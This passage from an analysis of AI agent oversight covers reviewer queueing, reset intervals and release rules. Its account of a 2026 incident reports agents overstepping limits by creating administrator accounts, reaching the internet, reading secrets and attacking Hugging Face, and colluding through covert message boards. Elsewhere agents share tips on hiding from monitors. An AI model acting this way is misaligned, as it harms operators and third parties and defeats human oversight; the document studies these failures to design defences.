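The reviewer numbers so far are based on reviewers being busy every minute of the day. But alerts arrive irregularly, and a team with no spare time can't catch up after a busy hour. Reviewers who are occupied 80% of the time have 12 spare minutes an hour and need five hours to clear an hour's backlog, while those occupied 95% of the time have three spare minutes an hour and need 20 hours.

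Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to calculate the delay. They treat the reviewing team as a single server, and their formula is

average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*,

where *ρ* is the share of time the team is busy, *m* is the average time to handle an item and *v* measures how much that time varies (the variance divided by the square of the average). In the simplest textbook queue *v* is 1. Adding the item's own handling time to the wait then gives a total of *m*/(1 − *ρ*).

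| Share of time busy | Average time from arrival to completion | For a ten-minute alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 handling times | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 5 handling times | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 10 handling times | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 95% | 20 handling times | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Increasing reviewers' workload by 19%, from 80% to 95% of their capacity, quadruples the delay. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. The five reviewers in the running example's table are at 100%, because 240 alerts at ten minutes each fill all 40 of their hours. To bring them down to 80%, the firm would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.0048% or hire a sixth reviewer and a part-time seventh.

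Sharing one queue among several people shortens the wait. With five reviewers who each take the next alert when they are free, the average total time still nearly triples, from about 1.6 handling times at 80% utilization to 4.5 at 95%.

A few long investigations increase the average delay for all alerts. Suppose 95% of alerts take ten minutes and the other 5% take two hours longer. The average handling time is 16 minutes, but under the single-server formula, the average time to complete an alert, including waiting, is about 2 hours 15 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and more than nine and a half hours at 95%. The firm could send the long cases to a separate team so that they don't delay the short ones.

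Reviewers need even more spare time to meet a deadline than to meet an average. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If one reviewer took ten minutes on average to handle such an alert, and the firm wanted 90% of them settled within 30 minutes, the reviewer could be busy only about 23% of the time under the simple queue model. A firm that wants fast answers has to pay people to be available, and the formulas for daily work leave out that cost.

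In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one item delays all the others, so as the queue grows, the best policy is to pass more low-risk items unread and spend less time on the rest. This is sensible for a company that wants to process work quickly and can correct mistakes later. It is more dangerous with residue, because a key that looks low-risk may be important, and agents are likely to create the most residue when reviewers are busiest.

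### How often to reset

More frequent resets with a review leave residue less time to do harm, but they cost more. A simple model gives the cheapest compromise. Let *T* be the time between resets and *F* the fixed cost of the review at each one. Harmful residue appears at an average rate *r*, and each item does harm *h* per unit of time until a review removes it. An item can appear at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for *T*/2. In one interval *rT* items appear, which together do harm worth *rhT*²/2. Dividing the costs by *T* gives

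cost per unit of time = *F*/*T* + *rhT*/2.

As *T* increases, the cost of reviews falls and the harm rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*F*/*T*² + *rh*/2, is zero, so the cheapest interval is

*T* = √(2*F*/(*rh*)).

Stock managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder goods. *F* excludes costs per event, because the firm pays them at the same rate however often it resets the agent. The cost of having the model read the log therefore doesn't affect the best interval between resets, but the cost of reviewing a fixed sample of 500 events at each reset does.

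Suppose an agent runs continuously, and each review has a fixed cost of $6, about six minutes of an analyst's time. The agent leaves one harmful item every 50 hours, and each item does $1.50 of harm an hour on average. The best interval between reviews is then *T* = √(2 × 6/(0.02 × 1.5)) = 20 hours. At that interval, the firm spends 30 cents an hour on reviews and loses 30 cents an hour to the harmful items. If the fixed cost were ten times as high, the best interval would be about three times as long, or 63 hours.

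Moderate errors in the estimates don't matter much. Resetting every 10 or 40 hours instead of every 20 would raise the cost by only 25%, from 60 to 75 cents an hour. But the firm may not know *h* to within a factor of 100, because a leftover key usually does nothing and very occasionally allows a disaster. An *h* of $1.50 an hour might stand for a one-in-a-million chance each hour of losing $1.5 million. If the true average were $150, the best interval would be two hours, and resetting every 20 hours would cost about five times the minimum.

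The formula also assumes that the review finds everything. If each review misses half of the harmful items, and an item missed once has the same chance of being found next time, harmful items remain longer and the best interval falls from 20 hours to about 11.5. If the review misses the same half every time, more frequent resets won't remove those items. They accumulate until the firm tries a different kind of check, and the best interval for the items the review can find rises to about 28 hours. A firm should therefore find out whether a second pass catches what the first one missed before it resets more often to make up for a weak review.

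The model leaves out several other factors. An agent that copies a customer database does most of the harm within minutes, and no practical reset interval would prevent that. Each reset also interrupts the agent's work, which the firm could include in *F*. More frequent resets take up more reviewer time, so they can lengthen the queue and leave residue in place longer than the formula predicts. The rate *r* may depend on how often the firm resets the agent, since a new instance with no record of its predecessor's key may create another.

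## Whether the reset has to wait for the review

When a reviewer is busy, the firm in the running example has to decide what happens to the agent in the meantime. It could hold every reset until someone has checked for residue. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. A reset destroys evidence that a reviewer needs.
2. Residue from one instance can influence the next.
3. A review before the reset finds that residue in time.
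4. Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids.

A reset ends one instance and starts another. The firm has reason to delay ending the old instance because evidence would be lost, and to delay starting the new one because residue could influence it. It can separate the two steps by stopping the agent immediately, copying what the agent held and starting the next instance later.

OpenAI's 2026 trouble with its package store is a good test of the argument, because staff removed a lot of residue and restarted the agents before the people in charge knew what some of it was for.

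### OpenAI's package store

OpenAI ran its agents in isolated containers, one for each run, and many had no internet access. The agents could reach the package store, Artifactory, through a shared login that let them write files. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own.

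By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the store, partly by using information from this message board. An internal team noticed the board around the same time. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model that could also reach the store and its messages, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI staff.

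On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store and created two administrator accounts. The next day's alert led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The activity went on for another week, until it overloaded the store late on 4 July.

While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised package repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the weakness the agents had used and removed the shared login from new workloads. A rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

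OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rebuild "had the side effect of clearing the message board". The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board at the time. On 8 July, about 63 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents created a new board there by a different method. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The attack on Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

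On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store readable without logging in. They used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. An alert that day finally led to a full investigation. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed the store from this environment.

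The episode is strong evidence that clearing residue without understanding its cause allows the problem to recur. The July rebuild removed the accounts, plugins and notes, but the agents still had a reason to communicate and a place to do it. OpenAI thinks training had also reinforced the habit. If so, part of the cause was in the model's weights, which a reset or clean-up could not change. Training may not have been necessary, though, since the agents that started the first board had never seen one.

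Reading every log might not have prevented the attack. Staff saw the board in late May and again in late June, and the June responders understood what the agents were using it for. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as calling constant monitoring of agent logs "101 of agent monitoring". He has a point, but more monitoring might only have produced more alerts like the one staff decided not to act on. OpenAI lacked a rule requiring staff to stop the run and tell the people who could keep it stopped. The title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes the response.

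OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". It has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

An inventory comparison might have helped more than reading more logs. The two administrator accounts existed for nine days before responders found an unauthorised account during the outage. A daily comparison with a list of approved accounts would probably have revealed both by 27 June, if it had covered the package store. The on-call staff might have found two unexplained administrator accounts harder to dismiss than suspicious network traffic.

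### How well the premises hold up

A reset destroys less evidence than the first premise suggests, because the audit log survives it. Other records do get lost, and Fortune (2026) asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity. But the firm running the agent can copy the transcript and working files before the reset. The premise therefore justifies delaying the reset until the copy finishes, which may take a few minutes, but not until someone has read it.

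Waiting also can't recover events that nobody recorded. In November 2025, OpenAI got a setting wrong while splitting up one of its services, and some audit-log events meant for its API customers were dropped. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in audit-log volume. A customer told it about the problem in February 2026. A reviewer who read those logs before every reset would have seen nothing wrong, so the firm should set an alert for unexpected drops in log volume.

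The second premise is true of some residue. The credential material from 19 July is the clearest case, because agents running on one model used what agents running on another had left. But a lot of harmful residue can do damage without a new instance. If an intruder has the sales-export agent's second key, they can use it whether or not the firm delays the reset. The firm should find that key quickly, but delaying the next instance doesn't speed up the search.

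Whether a review finds residue in time depends on both the check and what people do with the result. In the package-store episode, the check worked well enough on 27 June, but the premise still failed because nobody stopped the evaluation.

The fourth premise can be put as an inequality. Let *w* be the hours an agent waits at each reset and *c* the cost of an idle agent-hour. Let *p* be the chance that a reset leaves residue its successor would act on, *g* the chance that the review finds it, and *h* the harm that the successor would do before a later review caught up. Waiting is worthwhile when

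*p* × *g* × *h* > *w* × *c*.

Suppose the wait is half an hour and an idle agent costs $20 an hour. Each reset then costs an extra $10, which comes to $2,000 a day for the firm. If one reset in 1,000 leaves such residue and the review finds 90% of it, waiting is worthwhile only when *h* is more than about $11,000. These figures are invented, but the right answer will vary between agents, because one that can only read public reports will rarely enable that much harm, while one that can issue administrator keys easily might.

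*h* covers only the harm that waiting would prevent. A firm that includes the damage an intruder could do with an existing key will overestimate the benefit of delaying the reset.

### Ways to avoid a prior review

The firm could take a snapshot, which is a copy of the agent's disk and ideally its memory, preserve the logs, reset the agent and review everything afterwards. This removes the first premise and is cheap. If each snapshot takes up 10 gigabytes and is kept for 30 days, the firm will be storing about 60,000 gigabytes, which costs $100 a day at an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte per month.

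On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside account where agents stored data. When they contacted Hugging Face, it told them it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. This helped the companies realise that they might be investigating the same incident. If staff had deleted the files instead of saving them, making the connection might have taken longer.

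Someone still has to examine the evidence after it is saved. OpenAI preserved the store's storage on 5 July, presumably with the messages in it, and restarted its evaluations two days later without the responsible leaders knowing about the board. A later review therefore needs a deadline and a named person who must complete it. The firm also has to keep snapshots where its agents can't read them, because a snapshot may contain working keys and would otherwise become residue itself.

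A harsher alternative is to revoke all the agent's credentials and delete everything it created, without investigating why any of it exists. Hugging Face did something similar after the attack. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the company's staff had trouble telling malicious code from harmless benchmark code that the agents had scattered across its systems, and they rebuilt any system they had doubts about. This makes sense when replacing a system takes less time than finding out what happened to it.

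For the sales-export agent, automatic deletion would also remove the export the company asked for. The firm would have to exempt the approved key, job and bucket, so it still needs a written list of what the task authorised. It would also have to restore existing resources that the agent changed, such as the widened reporting role, because deleting what the agent created wouldn't undo those changes. Revoking credentials achieves little if an agent can still make new ones, as on 19 July. In that case the firm also has to replace the secret that the system uses to sign credentials.

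Deletion also leaves the cause in place. Fortune (2026) describes a German wiki where researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents used the pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

The firm could instead give each agent its own cloud account and destroy the whole account at the reset. The second premise would then no longer hold for anything inside the account, and nobody would need to list what the agent created. Destroying the account would disable a second key and delete everything it could open, even if no reviewer knew the key existed. Engineers or deployment software would first move approved results, such as the sales export, to a permanent account.

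OpenAI's containers already worked somewhat like disposable accounts. Each run had its own container, but messages passed between runs because the agents could all write to one shared store. A disposable account has the same weakness wherever an agent can reach a shared database, package store or mailing list. Destroying the account also doesn't undo changes the agent has made to outside services. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation found agents linked to OpenAI had made unauthorised test edits to Wikipedia articles, which never appeared publicly, and had tried but failed to break into a public note-taking tool.

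| Alternative | Premise it weakens or removes | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, then a later review | A reset destroys evidence | Residue that does harm before the review |
| Revoking and deleting without reading | Residue influences the next instance, for items the firm can list | Changes to existing resources, unlisted credentials, the cause of the problem |
| Disposable account | Residue influences the next instance, for everything in the account | Shared systems, outside services, results moved to a permanent account |

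Combining a snapshot with a disposable account leaves a firm much less to check before the next instance starts. If 26 of an agent's 30 changes were inside its own account, staff would have to check only the four in shared systems. At two minutes per change and 200 resets a day, that would take between three and four reviewers, compared with 25 to check all the changes.

### Three release rules

A release rule determines what the next instance may do before the review is complete. The firm could choose among these:

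- **Block until cleared.** The next instance doesn't start until the reviewer approves.
- **Reset but withhold credentials.** The next instance starts immediately, but it can't change anything outside its own working directory until the reviewer approves.
- **Reset now and review within a deadline.** The next instance starts with its usual access, and the firm completes the review within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. If the firm misses the deadline, the agent loses that access.

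An agent with read-only access can usually follow the deadline rule, since it should leave almost nothing behind, but the firm has to confirm that the access really is read-only. OpenAI meant its agents to download software from the package store, but the shared login also let them write files, and in June agents used that login to gain administrator access. A read-only agent can also copy secrets. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. The firm should then replace the secrets straight away rather than rely on delaying the reset.

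The rule on withholding credentials suits an agent that can create cloud resources, such as the one that set up the sales export. Its successor can read the next task and draft a plan while software compares the inventory with the baseline. If every change matches the authorised list, the software can release the credentials without involving a person. If it finds a second key, the new instance keeps working on its draft until staff have dealt with it. Withholding credentials only protects systems that require them. The second message board at OpenAI used requests that needed no login, so the firm would also have to block anonymous writing to any shared system.

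An agent that can issue credentials should wait for approval. The holder of a single unlisted administrator key could create more keys and undo every later revocation. The firm could relax this rule by changing how the agent works, for instance by having it request keys from a separate service that records each key, limits its permissions and sets an expiry date. If the agent is never able to sign credentials itself, it's no more dangerous than one that creates servers, and the firm can let it restart without credentials in the same way.

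Applying different rules to different agents greatly reduces the time lost to waiting. Suppose only ten of the firm's 200 daily resets involve agents that can issue credentials. If only those ten wait, for an hour each, the firm loses ten agent-hours a day, compared with 100 if all 200 wait half an hour.

The firm should also move an agent to a stricter rule when something looks wrong. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in the evaluation were using the store to move through the network. That would have been reason enough to block new runs, whatever access those agents were supposed to have.

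### While the agent waits

An agent that keeps working during its review can make the result out of date. If it makes 30 changes in a four-hour run, it will make about four more during a half-hour review. An agent that knows about the review could also use the time to hide something. The firm should therefore stop the agent before taking the final inventory, and suspend its credentials too, because a script it started on another machine may still be running.

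Stopping the agent for good after taking a snapshot is simpler than pausing it. A pause is useful mainly when the agent might need to resume the same task, for example after a false alarm. Either way, the command to stop may fail, so the firm can check the audit log for new requests from the agent's account before it begins the review. In OpenAI's September training incident, the monitors worked, but the automatic stop failed and someone had to cancel the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

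The reviewer may also be unavailable, perhaps because staff have gone home or the reviewing model has crashed. One precedent for handling this is Control Room, a system OpenAI uses to stop models across its research infrastructure. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer, and a decision to stop a job takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests to the models are blocked until it recovers. OpenAI introduced the system for its frontier research first and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

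If the firm let agents proceed whenever the reviewer was down, an agent could escape review by causing the failure. Blocking everything during a failure prevents this, although an agent could still disable the reviewer to interrupt other people's work. But blocking can be expensive when the reviewer is a person. Suppose the firm's resets are spread evenly over 24 hours and its staff work for eight. About 133 agents a day would finish outside working hours and wait an average of eight hours for review to resume. That is nearly 1,070 agent-hours, or about $21,000 a day at $20 an hour. At six minutes per review, the two or three reviewers would also need more than five hours to clear the morning's backlog, while new resets kept arriving.

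The release rules limit that cost if the firm decides in advance what each agent does when no reviewer is available. Read-only agents continue until their deadline, agents that create resources work on drafts without credentials, and agents that issue credentials stay stopped. If a stopped agent has urgent work, a named person on call can release it, and the system should record who did so and when the postponed review is due. No agent, including the reviewing model, should have that authority.

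A longer block also needs a condition for ending it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model it was using internally after seeing new kinds of failure. It restored limited access only after using those failures to build new tests, improve the model's training and add monitoring. For the package store, a comparable condition would have been an explanation of how separate agents all came to know the same techniques. Finding that explanation would have led the responsible leaders to the board before the evaluations resumed.
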